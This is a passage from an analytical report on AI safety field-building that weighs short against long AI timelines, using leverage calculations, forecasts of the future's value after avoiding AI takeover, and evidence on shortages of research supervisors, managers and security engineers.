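Continuous training takes longer to produce a net gain, because the second generation also gives up time to train the third. It takes about five years and eight months to overtake doing no training, but by ten years it has produced three times as much work. If the deadline were known, everyone would stop training three years before it, because later trainees could not do enough work to make up for the time spent training them. No one knows the deadline, so a field that keeps training until the danger is obvious may have most of its people in training when it needs them at work.

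A field cannot keep doubling for long. Reducing Suffering's *The Haste Consideration, Revisited*, a reply to Wage, argues that movements eventually run out of suitable people or at least find recruitment harder. Starting earlier then means a few more years at roughly the same final size. If a field levels off at 1,000 people, starting two years earlier adds at most about 2,000 person-years of work, however distant the deadline. That is a substantial gain for a small amount of early effort, but far less than doubling the field's total work.

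### Serial depth

Serial depth weakens the case for waiting, because it limits how far researchers can catch up later by adding people or AI systems. Ord compares research to a skyscraper, where builders must complete the structure of one storey before they start the next. If avoiding a risk takes a long series of new ideas, each dependent on the last, a large workforce hired at the end may spend much of its time waiting. This effect matters most for technical researchers, for whom nearsightedness is also strongest. Ord was less certain of serial depth than of his other effects. The business examples he knew suggested starting at most a couple of years ahead.

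Automated researchers would not remove this limit. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell 2026) gives the example of a robot factory that can hire any number of engineers with today's tools. The factory would not double its productivity in ten minutes, because the engineers have to identify, make and test improvements over several rounds. Some computations in AI experiments also have to wait for earlier ones to finish. More computing power lets researchers run more experiments at once, but shortening each experiment takes faster chips or some other technical advance. A million AI researchers would also have to combine their results and avoid duplicating one another's work.

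Trammell's argument is about how fast AI itself can improve, but it applies equally to safety research that people postpone until AI can do it. He does not claim that the limit is severe. AI agents can share code, results and training far more easily than people can, which might greatly raise the number able to work together usefully. He says hardly anyone has studied the size of the effect, and proposes giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period to see when extra agents stop helping. Running the same test with a safety problem would better show how much safety work people can leave until the end.

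It is also unclear whether safety research is harder to divide among researchers than other AI research. In the short online discussion *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research*, the person who asked found the idea intuitive and attributed it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. Another participant cited an interview in which Christiano appeared to reject it. The answer probably varies within the field. Different teams can test different models for dangerous behaviour at the same time, but nobody can work out the later parts of a theory until someone has found its basic concepts.

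The lag formula allows a rough comparison of nearsightedness and serial depth. Suppose a project consists of six experiments, each lasting six months and each designed from the result of the one before. The project takes three years, and adding teams doesn't shorten it. Waiting a year might help the researchers choose a better problem, but it raises the total lag to four years. On Kokotajlo's forecast, the chance of finishing in time then falls from about 70% to 50%, so waiting is worthwhile only if it makes the project at least 40% more valuable. On Ord's forecast, the chance falls from 90% to about 85%, so a 6% improvement is enough. Someone who expects AI soon therefore has much less reason to wait, although researchers who can learn which problem matters while running the first experiment don't have to choose between starting now and choosing a better problem.

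Waiting is more attractive when AI is likely to make the work much cheaper. A commenter on Nesov's post suggested postponing projects that are mostly engineering until AI can do the engineering cheaply. Having to do steps in sequence is a weak reason not to wait if the steps are short and AI can do them quickly, but a much stronger one if each step takes a long experiment or a new concept.

### Slow projects that remain the best choice

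Ord's 2026 conclusion favours slow work more than many short forecasts would suggest. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it would still be their best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines. He offers no calculation or survey for this, but reasons that people's best option is often several times better than their second best, so it can lose much of its value and still come first.

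On the lag formula alone, half looks too low for Ord's forecast. A project that takes five years keeps 80% of its value and one that takes ten keeps a little under 60%, so a project several times better than the alternative would nearly always remain the better choice. But Ord also considers how neglected direct work on AI safety is now, which he thinks can matter more than the lag. On Kokotajlo's forecast, a project with a lag of nearly 11 years keeps only 24% of its value, so it would have to be more than four times as good as an immediate alternative to remain the better choice.

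## Whether effort counts for more if transformative AI comes soon

The lag formula measures the chance that a project finishes in time, but gives a finished project the same value V whenever AI arrives. A new safety technique might matter much more in 2027, when few people have had time to look for one, than in 2045, when many others could have found it. Leverage is the good that a given effort would do if a particular scenario came true, leaving aside how likely that scenario is. Someone who sees only a 10% chance of AI in 2027 could still sensibly plan for it if her work would do more than nine times as much good then as in the later scenarios.

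### Probability, risk and value

For work meant to stop AI systems from taking over, the expected value of an action is

Σ P(s) × ΔR(s) × V(s),

summed over the scenarios s. P(s) is the probability of the scenario, ΔR(s) is the amount by which the action lowers the risk of takeover there, and V(s) is how good the future would be if humanity avoided takeover. Leverage is ΔR(s) × V(s).

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives in 2027 and a 40% chance that it arrives in 2035. She could cut the risk by 0.03 percentage points if it arrives in 2027 and by 0.01 if it arrives in 2035, and she thinks the two futures would be equally good. She could cut the risk by three times as much in the 2027 case, but the 2035 case is twice as likely, so planning for 2027 is one and a half times as valuable.

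Most arguments about leverage concern ΔR. In *What timelines to act on* (2026), the AI policy researcher Oscar Delaney lists the main arguments on each side and finds those for short timelines slightly stronger.

### Fewer people will have worked on the problem

If transformative AI comes early, fewer people will have worked on making it safe, so each of them contributes a larger share of the total. In Cotton-Barratt's 2015 model, this argument from neglectedness depends on uncertainty about how hard AI safety is, because estimates of its difficulty could reasonably span several orders of magnitude. Going from 100 to 1,000 researcher-years should therefore raise the chance of success about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. One extra year of work then raises that chance by an amount proportional to 1/x, where x is all the relevant work that anyone will do before transformative AI arrives.

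Cotton-Barratt multiplied three ratios, each comparing AI within 20 years with AI 20 to 70 years away. The median estimates were 0.22 for relative probability, 1.5 for how well today's work would suit each problem, and 10 for how much more work the later problem would receive. Their product is 3.3, the threefold advantage for early AI described above. If the probability ratio is left out, work on early AI has 15 times the leverage. But the five estimates of the third ratio ranged from 1.4 to 30, and with 1.4 the product falls to 0.46, which favours work on the later problem.

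Today's growth rates lead to a similar result. If yearly work grows by a steady 25%, which is close to McAleese's estimates, the total ever done also grows by about 25% a year. By the end of 2035 the total will be about six times what it was at the end of 2027, so an extra year of work would have about a sixth of the effect.

This advantage disappears under Cotton-Barratt's other assumption, that work attracts more work. Adding 1% to the total now would also make the 2035 total 1% larger, and on a logarithmic scale a 1% increase is worth the same at either date. Neglectedness therefore matters most for work that draws in nobody else, such as testing one company's model before release, and much less for recruitment or a paper that opens up a new topic.

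A distant date doesn't guarantee a crowded field either. If AI takes until 2045 because progress stalls, governments and donors may lose interest.

### Familiar companies and methods

If transformative AI comes soon, safety workers already have a good idea of which companies will build it, what methods they will use and which politicians will be in office. Some work at those companies or collaborate with them, which gives them some influence. Forethought expects this influence to shrink as AI projects become more crowded, and to shrink further if governments take the projects over or development moves to China.

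Predictability seems to be a weaker argument than neglectedness. The researchers Cotton-Barratt asked gave it a median factor of only 1.5, and one thought today's work would suit the later problem better. Knowing who will make a decision is also much less useful to someone who cannot influence that person. If companies automate AI research by the end of 2027, the Trump administration will still be in office, and Delaney points out that anyone who thinks it is unusually unlikely to listen to calls for AI safety rules has a reason to plan for later dates.

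### Plans that can wait

Delaney also argues that it is easier to move from short-term to long-term plans than the other way round. Someone who prepares for transformative AI in 2027 has time to choose a new plan if it doesn't arrive, but someone who prepares for 2045 may find out too late that it is coming sooner. Work aimed at short timelines may also be useful later, since a team that tests today's models can turn to new problems and a regulation may stay in force for decades.

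Still, some work that prepares for transformative AI arriving late has to begin early. Delaney gives the example of building a community, which cannot all be done in the final year. Forethought adds that developing AI safety work in China will probably take a long time and will matter most if China leads. The argument for favoring short timelines is about which work to do first, and it is strongest when the long-term projects would lose little by starting in 2028.

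### How much of the danger is early

People who think AI is fairly safe may have another reason to focus on transformative AI coming soon, which Delaney calls "firefighting". If the overall risk of catastrophe is low, much of it may come from AI arriving unusually early, when the world is least prepared.

Suppose transformative AI has a 20% chance of arriving early, with a 30% risk of catastrophe, and an 80% chance of arriving late, with a 10% risk. Early arrival contributes 6 percentage points of risk (0.2 × 0.3) and late arrival 8 (0.8 × 0.1), so early arrival accounts for 43% of the total risk. That is more than twice its 20% probability, but early arrival would account for most of the risk only if its risk of catastrophe were above 40%.

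Delaney suggests the median catastrophe might fall at the 20th percentile of someone's timeline, the date by which they think AI has a one-in-five chance of arriving. In this example it falls at the 30th, assuming the risk is the same at all late dates. The argument also weakens as risk rises, because no risk can exceed 100%. If the late date carried an 80% risk, even certain catastrophe at the early date would make up only 24% of the total risk.

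### A high risk is not always a reducible one

Transformative AI that comes early may be dangerous because there is no time to do anything about it. In MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), Yudkowsky imagines a security expert who hears about a badly led company that makes trading drones. Tactful advice might improve the odds against a secure product fivefold, from 1,000,000:1 to 200,000:1, but the chance of success would still round to 0.0%. The expert would see more point in helping a project with a 15% chance, which the same fivefold improvement in the odds would raise to 47%.

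On a logistic success curve, a given improvement multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, whatever the starting odds. This would be roughly true if research had to reach some unknown standard and each piece of work brought it closer to that standard. The table shows the effect of an effort that doubles the odds.

| Risk before | Risk after | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
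| 10% | 5.3% | 4.7 |
| 30% | 17.6% | 12.4 |
| 50% | 33.3% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 81.8% | 8.2 |
| 99% | 98.0% | 1.0 |

If the risk is 30% at the early date and 10% at the late date, the effort prevents 2.6 times as much risk at the early date. But the late date is four times as likely, so it still accounts for about 60% of the expected benefit. If the risk is instead 90% at the early date and 50% at the late date, the effort prevents twice as much risk at the late date, even though the early date is far more dangerous.

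Doubling the odds of a good outcome may take much less work in a neglected field. If each doubling of total work multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, one more year of work reduces risk in proportion to p(1 − p)/x, where p is the risk and x is the total work. If the risk is 50% at the late date and the field will have done six times as much work by then, a year of work reduces risk more at the early date unless the early risk is above about 96%. If today's work compounds as the field grows, the sixfold difference no longer matters, and the late date offers the larger reduction whenever the early risk is above 50%. For most people, the answer depends more on how they expect the field to grow than on how dangerous they think early AI would be.

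Nobody has measured where AI safety lies on this curve, or whether success follows such a curve. Yudkowsky has since described humanity's prospects as far down the curve. *Success without dignity*, an essay on how humanity might avoid an AI takeover with only modest preparation, puts us in the middle, where extra effort does the most good. Someone who accepts Yudkowsky's view if transformative AI arrives early, but is more hopeful if it arrives late, has a strong reason to plan for late dates.

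### Reasons to expect more leverage later

If timelines are long, the growth that Ord described has more years to compound. Forethought estimates that effective altruism has grown by 10–25% a year and thinks similar growth could continue for 10 to 20 years. At those rates, the movement's resources would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027, and between about 5.5 and 55 times as large in 2045. But growth raises the leverage of today's effort only if that effort contributes to the growth; otherwise, growth makes the field more crowded.

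The field should also understand its problems better by then. Forethought notes that researchers began analysing some serious dangers, such as AI-enabled coups, in depth only in the last few years. Another 8 to 18 years of science and philosophy might reveal much better ways to respond. But part of that gain is illusory because of nearsightedness. Researchers may need several years just to get as close to the systems of 2035 as they already are to those of 2027.

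Many people in AI safety are young, and Delaney expects them to have more influence once they reach senior positions. This is a good reason for a student to prepare for transformative AI arriving in 2035 or later. By the same reasoning, an experienced official who may have retired by 2045 has good reason to prepare for it arriving early.

Very pessimistic people have their own reason to focus on longer timelines. Ladish, in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), borrows a rule from the card game Magic that a player who is losing badly should work out which future draws could still win the game and plan for one of them. Delaney applies this to timelines. If someone expects AI to cause catastrophe in almost every case where it comes soon, then AI comes later in most of the worlds where humanity survives, and she may do more good by preparing for those.

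Readers of Ladish's post warned that nobody can list all the ways AI might turn out well, whereas a card player can list the winning draws. One suggested that improving one's general position is usually better than betting on a single route. Ladish accepted that real routes are hard to find and said the first task is often to look for them. The warning also applies to timelines. A pessimist who gives up on scenarios where transformative AI arrives in 2027, because she cannot see how they could go well, may have missed something, and the loss would be large if the risk from early AI is 50% rather than 99%.

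### Attempts to put a number on it

Delaney concludes that the safety community should perhaps focus on 30th-percentile timelines. That means about 2033 on Ord's distribution, interpolating between the points he reports, and early 2029 on the Kokotajlo distribution that Ord uses. Delaney calls the exercise very simplistic and agrees with Ord that people should in principle weigh every date. He also thinks staff at leading developers and in key government posts should plan for earlier dates than high-school students should, even if they all accept the same forecast. He doesn't estimate the size of the considerations on either side, so the 30th percentile is a judgement rather than a calculation.

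Trevor Levin's *Timelines to what?* (Multiplier, 2026) gives a numerical example of a person choosing between an entry-level policy job in January 2027 and a two-year master's degree. The degree would make her 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036. If she plans only for a median date at the end of 2033, the options tie, because seven years of work without the degree produce as much as five years at 1.4 times the output.

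Levin then asks when people will make the most important decisions about AI, which may be well before or after any technical milestone. He uses estimates from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who sees a 50% chance of fully automated AI research by March 2031. Greenblatt places 15% of the important decisions before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. With these weights, getting the degree is the better choice. Levin next multiplies the pre-2029 weight by three and the post-2036 weight by one third, to reflect how neglected and predictable the early years are. Rescaled to total 100%, the weights become 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%, and getting the degree is no longer the better choice.

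Levin warns that these multipliers may be "totally wrong". They crudely reuse answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey by the funder Coefficient Giving. But the conclusion about the degree doesn't depend on multipliers this large. If each weight represents the value of working in that period, she loses the 15% before 2029 by taking the degree and gains 18% (40% of the 45% between 2029 and 2036). Any early multiplier above 1.2 would reverse that result. With a multiplier of three, the degree would have to double her effectiveness to make up for the lost early work.

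### What the future is worth after a takeover is avoided

In their January 2026 note for Forethought, Mia Taylor and the philosopher Will MacAskill consider the term V, the value of the future if people prevent an AI takeover, which most discussions of leverage leave out. Preventing a takeover achieves much less if a few people then rule the world permanently than if a free and thoughtful society follows. V may therefore depend on when transformative AI arrives, which would change how much each percentage point of risk reduction is worth.

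The estimates in the table assume that nearly all the value lies in reaching a "near-best" future. Each author estimated the chances of avoiding several problems over the next century that would make such a future very unlikely. Fewer than 20 people might control almost all resources, or a war or engineered pandemic might badly damage civilisation. Too few of the people with power might have values that would lead to good results after careful reflection. Even with good values, people might settle on mistaken beliefs or fail to bargain with those who want something different. Each estimate assumes that the earlier problems are avoided, and the last row multiplies the estimates.

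| Chance of | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Empowering good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
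| Product | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

MacAskill is much more pessimistic than Taylor, but only the ratios between dates affect the choice of scenario. The paper's calculation, which uses rounded products, makes the future worth 29% more in 2035 than in 2027 on Taylor's estimates and 54% more on MacAskill's. Someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in 2035 would therefore have higher leverage in 2027 only if they could cut it by more than 1.29 or 1.54 points then. Without the rounding, the thresholds are 1.31 and 1.56 points.

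Forethought printed 0.14 for Taylor's 2045 product, but her estimates multiply to about 0.16. On her figures, this makes the future in 2035 worth 75% more than in 2045, not 93%. MacAskill's ratio rises from 58% to 62%. Both authors' figures still make 2035 the most valuable date.

Taylor's reasoning about power shows why 2035 comes out best. She puts the chance that the United States gains a decisive advantage over every other country at 85% in 2027, 55% in 2035 and 35% in 2045. If it does, she puts the risk of a coup at 22%, 10% and 7% for those years, falling because progress is slower and institutions are better prepared. China's chance of a decisive advantage rises from 10% to 30% and then 50%, and she thinks about half of those cases would lead to extreme concentration of power. The American route contributes about 19 percentage points of risk in 2027 and only 2 in 2045, while the Chinese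 route rises from 5 points to 25.

This explains only part of the gap between 2027 and 2035. The first row of the table raises the value of the later date by 5% for Taylor and 8% for MacAskill, while the rows on values and reflection each raise it by 10% to 22%. Less extreme concentration of power affects those rows too, but they are the hardest to estimate. Taylor calls her numbers there "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is particularly unsure of his estimates for reflection.

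Taylor and MacAskill say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have made 2027 the most valuable date. They first expected longer timelines to be better, but changed their minds after considering how much more likely China would be to lead if AI came later. One reader objected that the note hardly explains why the United States would lose its lead. The note does give reasons, including that China may learn to make advanced chips and could expand industrial production faster, but a reader who rejects them would find 2045 considerably more attractive. Taylor and MacAskill consider the idea that V matters, more than their figures for it, to be their main contribution.

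### Who should plan for which date

The estimates of V set a threshold, but Forethought gives no numbers for how much risk anyone could remove at each date. Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that researchers and policymakers who know the field well and can start immediately would pass the threshold in 2027. The earlier examples suggest that passing it is easy. If the risk is 30% at the early date and 10% at the later one, an effort that doubles the odds of success removes 2.6 times as much risk at the early date, even before counting neglectedness. But someone who thinks 2035 is twice as likely as 2027 would need to remove between 2.6 and 3.1 times as much risk in 2027 as in 2035 for work aimed at the two dates to have equal expected value.

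The authors wrote when almost two years remained before the end of 2027. By late 2026 only about one year remains, so their advice to people doing direct work now applies to fewer projects, mainly those that can produce results within months. They think funders have more leverage under medium timelines, because new organisations need time before they can use large sums well.

For work to improve futures in which AI doesn't take over, leverage is instead the chance of avoiding takeover multiplied by the improvement in V. Taylor and MacAskill expect takeover to be less likely on longer timelines, because more people will have worked on prevention and slower progress leaves more time to react. Many prevention methods also use weaker, trusted AI models to supervise stronger ones, which becomes harder when capabilities jump. They acknowledge one reason to think the opposite, which is that today's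 models acquire a good understanding of human values by learning from human writing, and later kinds of AI might lack that understanding.

They are unsure whether people could improve the future more if transformative AI arrives early or late. Society will understand the problems better later, but the safety community will probably have less influence over whoever builds the AI. This uncertainty matters a great deal. If the risk of takeover is 30% early and 10% late, the chance of avoiding it rises from 70% to 90%, but that advantage would disappear if people could do 22% less good at the later date.

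Taylor and MacAskill's advice therefore depends on the type of work and resource. They say people who can work directly on preventing AI takeover now should lean towards short timelines, and funders of that work should lean towards 2035. They tentatively advise people trying to improve a future without takeover to focus on later dates, such as 2045.

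## Technical safety researchers and the people who supervise them

Technical researchers can start reducing the risk of an AI takeover immediately, so Taylor and MacAskill's advice to favour short timelines applies to many of them. Thousands of people want to join them, but far fewer can supervise newcomers, which requires choosing worthwhile projects, spotting flawed experiments and knowing when to give up on an idea.

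### How a shortage of supervisors affects hiring

MATS Research found in its late-2025 interviews that organisations with nobody free to train juniors hire only people who need little supervision, usually experienced researchers who can set their own agenda and contribute at once.

Such an employer has to avoid hiring mistakes, because a weak hire takes up supervision that is already scarce. Interviewees therefore gave most weight to having worked with a candidate themselves, or to a strong recommendation from someone whose judgement they trusted. They found these more informative than credentials, interviews or even publications. Capable newcomers without such contacts will struggle to get a first job, and those who never get one do not become supervisors.

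Fellowships are the main way round this problem. A fellowship is a short paid programme, often about three months long, in which a newcomer does research under an experienced mentor, who can then vouch for them. Some employers thought three months was too short to tell whether a researcher could work independently or did well only under close supervision.

Some large organisations could have supervised more juniors but could not get internal approval for the posts.

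Other evidence is mixed. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) found that most advertised jobs were for people with one to nine years of experience and few were for senior staff. But employers often told the charity that they would love to hire very experienced people, so advertisements may understate that demand. In *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, Barnes (2025) reports that leaders of AI safety organisations found it hardest to hire chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI. Senior researchers are not on the list. Barnes gives no counts and the survey was not limited to technical organisations, so it does not contradict the interviews, but it suggests that the shortage of supervisors is only one of several.

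Several of Barnes's respondents also thought that one to three years of relevant experience, plus a short course or fellowship, could be enough to get a job outside technical research. That exception is consistent with the higher bar MATS Research found for technical research.

### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

A shortage of senior researchers could mean a lack of people with original ideas or a lack of people who can run a team. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, which yams, Jones and colleagues wrote for MATS in 2024 after 31 interviews, separates these skills by dividing researchers into three types:

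- Iterators run experiments quickly, learn from the results and usually build on an existing line of research.
- Connectors link theory to experiments and start new lines of research. Christiano is one of the examples.
- Amplifiers understand the research well enough to take part in it, but are most useful as managers and communicators who make other people more productive.

In 2024, the need for each type depended on an organisation's size. Organisations with fewer than ten staff usually pursued the ideas of one founder, a Connector, and the founding team could manage itself, so they wanted Iterators to run the experiments. Organisations with around 20 staff also needed Amplifiers. Safety teams at the leading developers had long lists of experiments waiting and most wanted experienced Iterators. The table compares these findings with those of MATS Research from late 2025.

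| Type | Demand in early 2024 | Demand in late 2025 | What employers expected next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterators | First choice at developers and small organisations | Still strongly preferred for technical research | Less need for junior staff who carry out experiments, within two to five years |
| Connectors | Low, except for people with a strong record | Lower than for Iterators | More valuable within two years, according to most technical organisations |
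| Amplifiers | First choice at organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Growing | More need for people who can manage and communicate |

Many interviewees in 2024 wanted something like 50 more Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them, and one or two Connectors. Iterators would outnumber Amplifiers five to one in a count of vacancies, but an employer could hardly use them without the Amplifiers, so the strong demand for Iterators does not mean that they were the constraint.

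A member of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of AI models, made a similar objection to the 2024 report, saying that management was the most important role the team was trying to fill and that a lack of it was likely to limit the team's growth. A co-author of the report replied with an estimate that a manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators and accounts for about half of the team's output, and so is worth 2.5 to 5 employees. The manager's marginal value is even higher where suitable Iterators are already waiting, as in the earlier supervisor example.

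The field's need for Connectors is harder to assess by asking employers. One reader compared it to asking companies how many chief executives they want. An organisation built around one founder's ideas has little use for a second founder, even if the field badly needs new ideas. MATS Research partly accepts this in its 2026 study, suggesting that people who set new research agendas may be worth more to the field than extra staff for existing ones. By then it had also narrowed its definition of a Connector to someone who creates an entirely new approach to research, which may explain part of the apparent change in demand.

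John Teichman, who conducted the later interviews, thought the 2024 report's three types were still useful. His impression was that developers still wanted Iterators but expected AI to replace most of their skills within a few years, so they increasingly looked for Iterators with a Connector's judgement. Teichman called the earlier predictions "directionally correct". That seems generous, because the 2024 interviewees' predictions about future needs had not consistently pointed in one direction.

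### Research managers

Supervising research involves two jobs that can be split between people. The first is judging which questions are worth asking and whether the answers are sound. The second is keeping projects on schedule, helping researchers who are stuck and sorting out problems within the team. Research managers mainly do the second. MATS describes its research managers as people who guide, coordinate and support researchers.

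80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) calls research management a "substantial bottleneck". Research managers need some knowledge of AI safety, good interpersonal skills and management experience, but most people who care about AI safety would rather do research than manage it. A good research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher, and 80,000 Hours suggests recruiting project managers, people managers and executive coaches. Its account draws mainly on a conversation with Ryan Kidd of MATS, so it adds little independent evidence, although 80,000 Hours says other leaders have told it similar things.

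Employers can worsen the shortage by expecting one person to fill several roles. Anthropic's interpretability team wanted a manager with experience in a research or engineering environment, skill in managing people and projects, and enthusiasm for its agenda. Google DeepMind splits the work between people managers and research leads, and yams and colleagues expected Anthropic to relax its requirements if the shortage became severe.

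Suppose a senior researcher spends one day a week supervising each of four juniors and the fifth day on her own research. If a research manager does half of the supervision each junior needs, the senior researcher can supervise eight juniors in the same four days. The manager makes room for four more researchers without having to judge any experiments. The gain would be smaller in practice, because the two would have to spend time keeping each other informed.

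Some early-career researchers could also do this work. *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract* (2026) argues that someone who has done a little research but has no full-time job may learn more from three months as a research manager than from three months on their own project. The post's author had managed six research groups on one programme before becoming a fellow on another. If people at that stage can do the job well, a funder could add research managers within months. The shortage of people with good research judgement would then be the harder of the two to fix.

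### Two thousand fellows a year

The supply of junior researchers has grown greatly. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Weronika Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish technical research fellowships in 2026. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and some leave places unfilled.

The acceptance rate overstates how hard it is to become a fellow, because it is calculated per application, not per person. If everyone applied to ten programmes that each accepted 3%, and nobody won two places, 30% of applicants would get in somewhere. Still, programmes with thousands of applications can spend very little time on each, and Zurek notes that even the best selection methods only moderately predict how well people will do a job. So the programmes are probably rejecting many people who would have done well.

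MATS reports that about 80% of the people who took part before 2025 now work in AI safety or security. Zurek warns that MATS is unusually prestigious and may place more of its fellows than other programmes do, particularly short or remote ones. Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* also found roughly 80% among 647 profiles from nine fellowships. But he included only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, had no formal definition of working in AI safety, and told readers to treat the result as a rough indication. He found that 11% went on to another fellowship, and roughly estimated that 4.5% worked at leading AI developers but not on their safety teams.

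Neither figure shows how many fellows would have entered the field anyway. The 80% rate also can't apply to this year's fellows unless the field is growing far faster than the available counts suggest. At that rate, 1,600 to 2,000 people would enter the field in a single year, but McAleese counted only about 1,100 in the whole field in 2025, and his growth rate for technical staff implies about 125 more people a year. His count is probably too low, and some fellows attend two programmes or already have jobs in the field, but those corrections would have to be very large to close the gap. If each manager can take five to ten people, 1,600 to 2,000 newcomers would need 160 to 400 more managers.

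Fellowship programmes are still expanding. MATS moved to three cohorts a year in autumn 2026, and OpenAI began a pilot fellowship that September. Anthropic has its own fellows programme. Many of the mentors are researchers at the leading developers, so new fellowships may compete for the senior researchers' time they are meant to supplement. A programme that brought in mentors from outside the field would do more to relieve the shortage.

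### Security staff and engineers inside the developers

Fellowships train few people for two other kinds of technical work. One is information security, which protects AI companies' models and systems from theft and sabotage. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026) analysed three years of advertisements on the 80,000 Hours job board. Information security was one of the main skills in 48.7% of the 645 postings from AI companies, compared with 39.2% for software engineering and 37.1% for research. Across all employers, it was one of the main skills in 18.7% of postings.

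These percentages do not cover all hiring by AI companies, because 80,000 Hours lists only jobs it thinks could do a lot of good. They also measure how often employers advertised, not how long posts stayed empty. Zurek's finding that very few programmes train people for AI security strengthens the evidence of a shortage. She thinks new programmes would probably be valuable, but is unsure for how long, because models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos may take over some of the work. If that happens soon, an experienced security engineer from another industry would be a safer choice than a new trainee, because the engineer can start sooner.

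The other gap is in implementation, which means building safety methods into the products AI companies release. MATS Research distinguishes this from safety research, which tests new ideas. An engineer who makes a model produce fewer harmful answers must also check that it still follows instructions, writes good code and gets its facts right. Nobody can learn to balance these goals properly outside a leading developer, because the balance depends on the company's own systems. Implementation also requires senior software engineering skills, which usually take years in industry to acquire.

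Developers therefore fill most of these posts with engineers they already employ. A fellowship graduate with good research results may be a strong candidate for a research team but unsuited to implementation work. Outside funders can do little about this shortage directly, because its size depends partly on how many engineers a company is willing to move from other products.

### What employers expect AI to take over

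Some teams at the leading developers told MATS Research that AI had completely changed how they worked within three years. AI agents can now write whole features of a program, but senior engineers get much better results from them than juniors do, because they notice when the code is badly designed and tell the agent how to improve it. Juniors often accept what the agent produces and build programs that somebody has to rewrite.

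Employers therefore expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to carry out technical work. They would want more people who could direct AI systems and check their work, and more with research taste, which means knowing which questions are promising and how large a project should be. Employers already found taste one of the hardest skills to develop in people.

In the other direction, Cognitive Revolution's January 2026 podcast episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* describes how coding agents are starting to lower the engineering barrier to success in AI research. Both effects can occur together. Agents greatly help people who have good ideas but mediocre programming skills, and reduce the advantage of those whose main strength was fast programming. Juniors who lack good ideas and can't check the code may become harder to employ.

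How much this raises the value of supervisors depends on how human and AI work combine. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* contrasts two models. In the additive model, people and AI systems each contribute a share of the research. If people do 10 units and AI does 90, 10% more human effort raises the total only from 100 to 101. In the multiplicative model, people direct and judge everything AI does, so 10% more human effort raises output by 10% however much AI labour there is. Employers' comments about senior engineers fit the multiplicative model better, but they were describing software, where a failed test often reveals a mistake. Errors in safety research can be much harder to detect.

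The employers' forecast covers roughly the end of 2027 to the end of 2030. If AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, AI will take over research judgement at about the same time as the junior work, so human judgement may be especially scarce for only a very short time. People might still want to check safety research themselves, because they could not yet be sure that the AI was trustworthy. If full automation comes in 2035, AI could run most experiments for five to eight years while people choose and check them. Human supervisors would then be more valuable, and the field would have time to train them.

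### Two years or more than ten

With two years left, the scarcest technical people are those who can lead a project or supervise others almost immediately. Most of them will have to come from outside AI safety. According to *Building the field of AI safety*, the few applicants who meet employers' standards tend to receive several offers, so an organisation that hires one by offering a higher salary may just leave another organisation's post empty. Hiring an experienced machine learning researcher from industry or a good manager from another field increases the number of such people in AI safety.

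In *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (July 2026), 80,000 Hours announced a change that similarly prioritizes experienced people. The charity stopped listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change because AI had progressed faster than expected, but it still lists junior jobs in those areas.

Some juniors are also worth training on a short timeline. A reply in the discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026) reports that many people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved. The earlier estimate of three years or more to break even assumed a two-year wait and a full year of the trainer's time. If a newcomer starts contributing after one year, at half the trainer's output, and needs only three months of the trainer's time, their work makes up for that time within 18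 months of starting.

That probably describes unusually well-prepared people. yams and colleagues thought most people need years to develop the necessary skills and said MATS prefers applicants who are already 90% of the way there. Even Iterators with strong technical backgrounds can need six months or more to retrain. The shortest scenario leaves only about a year after late 2026, so it makes sense then to train people who need only a little context and to leave longer courses for later dates.

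If transformative AI is ten or more years away, many of today's junior researchers will become supervisors before it arrives. Iterators develop judgement by running many experiments and discussing the results. Connectors usually take longer, because they need years of reading and argument to refine their ideas. MATS Research therefore wants programmes to produce people who will eventually mentor others, even though employers currently prefer people who need no mentoring.

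This is also the main argument against hiring fewer juniors now. Suppose juniors take five years to become supervisors, and organisations hire none in 2027, 2028 and 2029. Nobody would notice a shortage of new supervisors until 2032, but no juniors would be promoted from then until the end of 2034. If 10% of supervisors leave each year, a field that started 2032 with 100 would have 73 by the end of 2034. With four juniors per supervisor, it could supervise 108 fewer juniors just before the 2035 scenario. Managers hired from other industries could fill part of the gap, but few would have the research judgement that comes from years in the field.

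The argument doesn't require nearly 2,000 fellows a year, though. If one junior in four eventually becomes a supervisor, replacing ten supervisors a year takes 40 juniors, and increasing the number of supervisors by 20% a year takes 80 more. A field of this size could admit far fewer people and still avoid the later shortage, if those it admitted got enough supervision to become good researchers.

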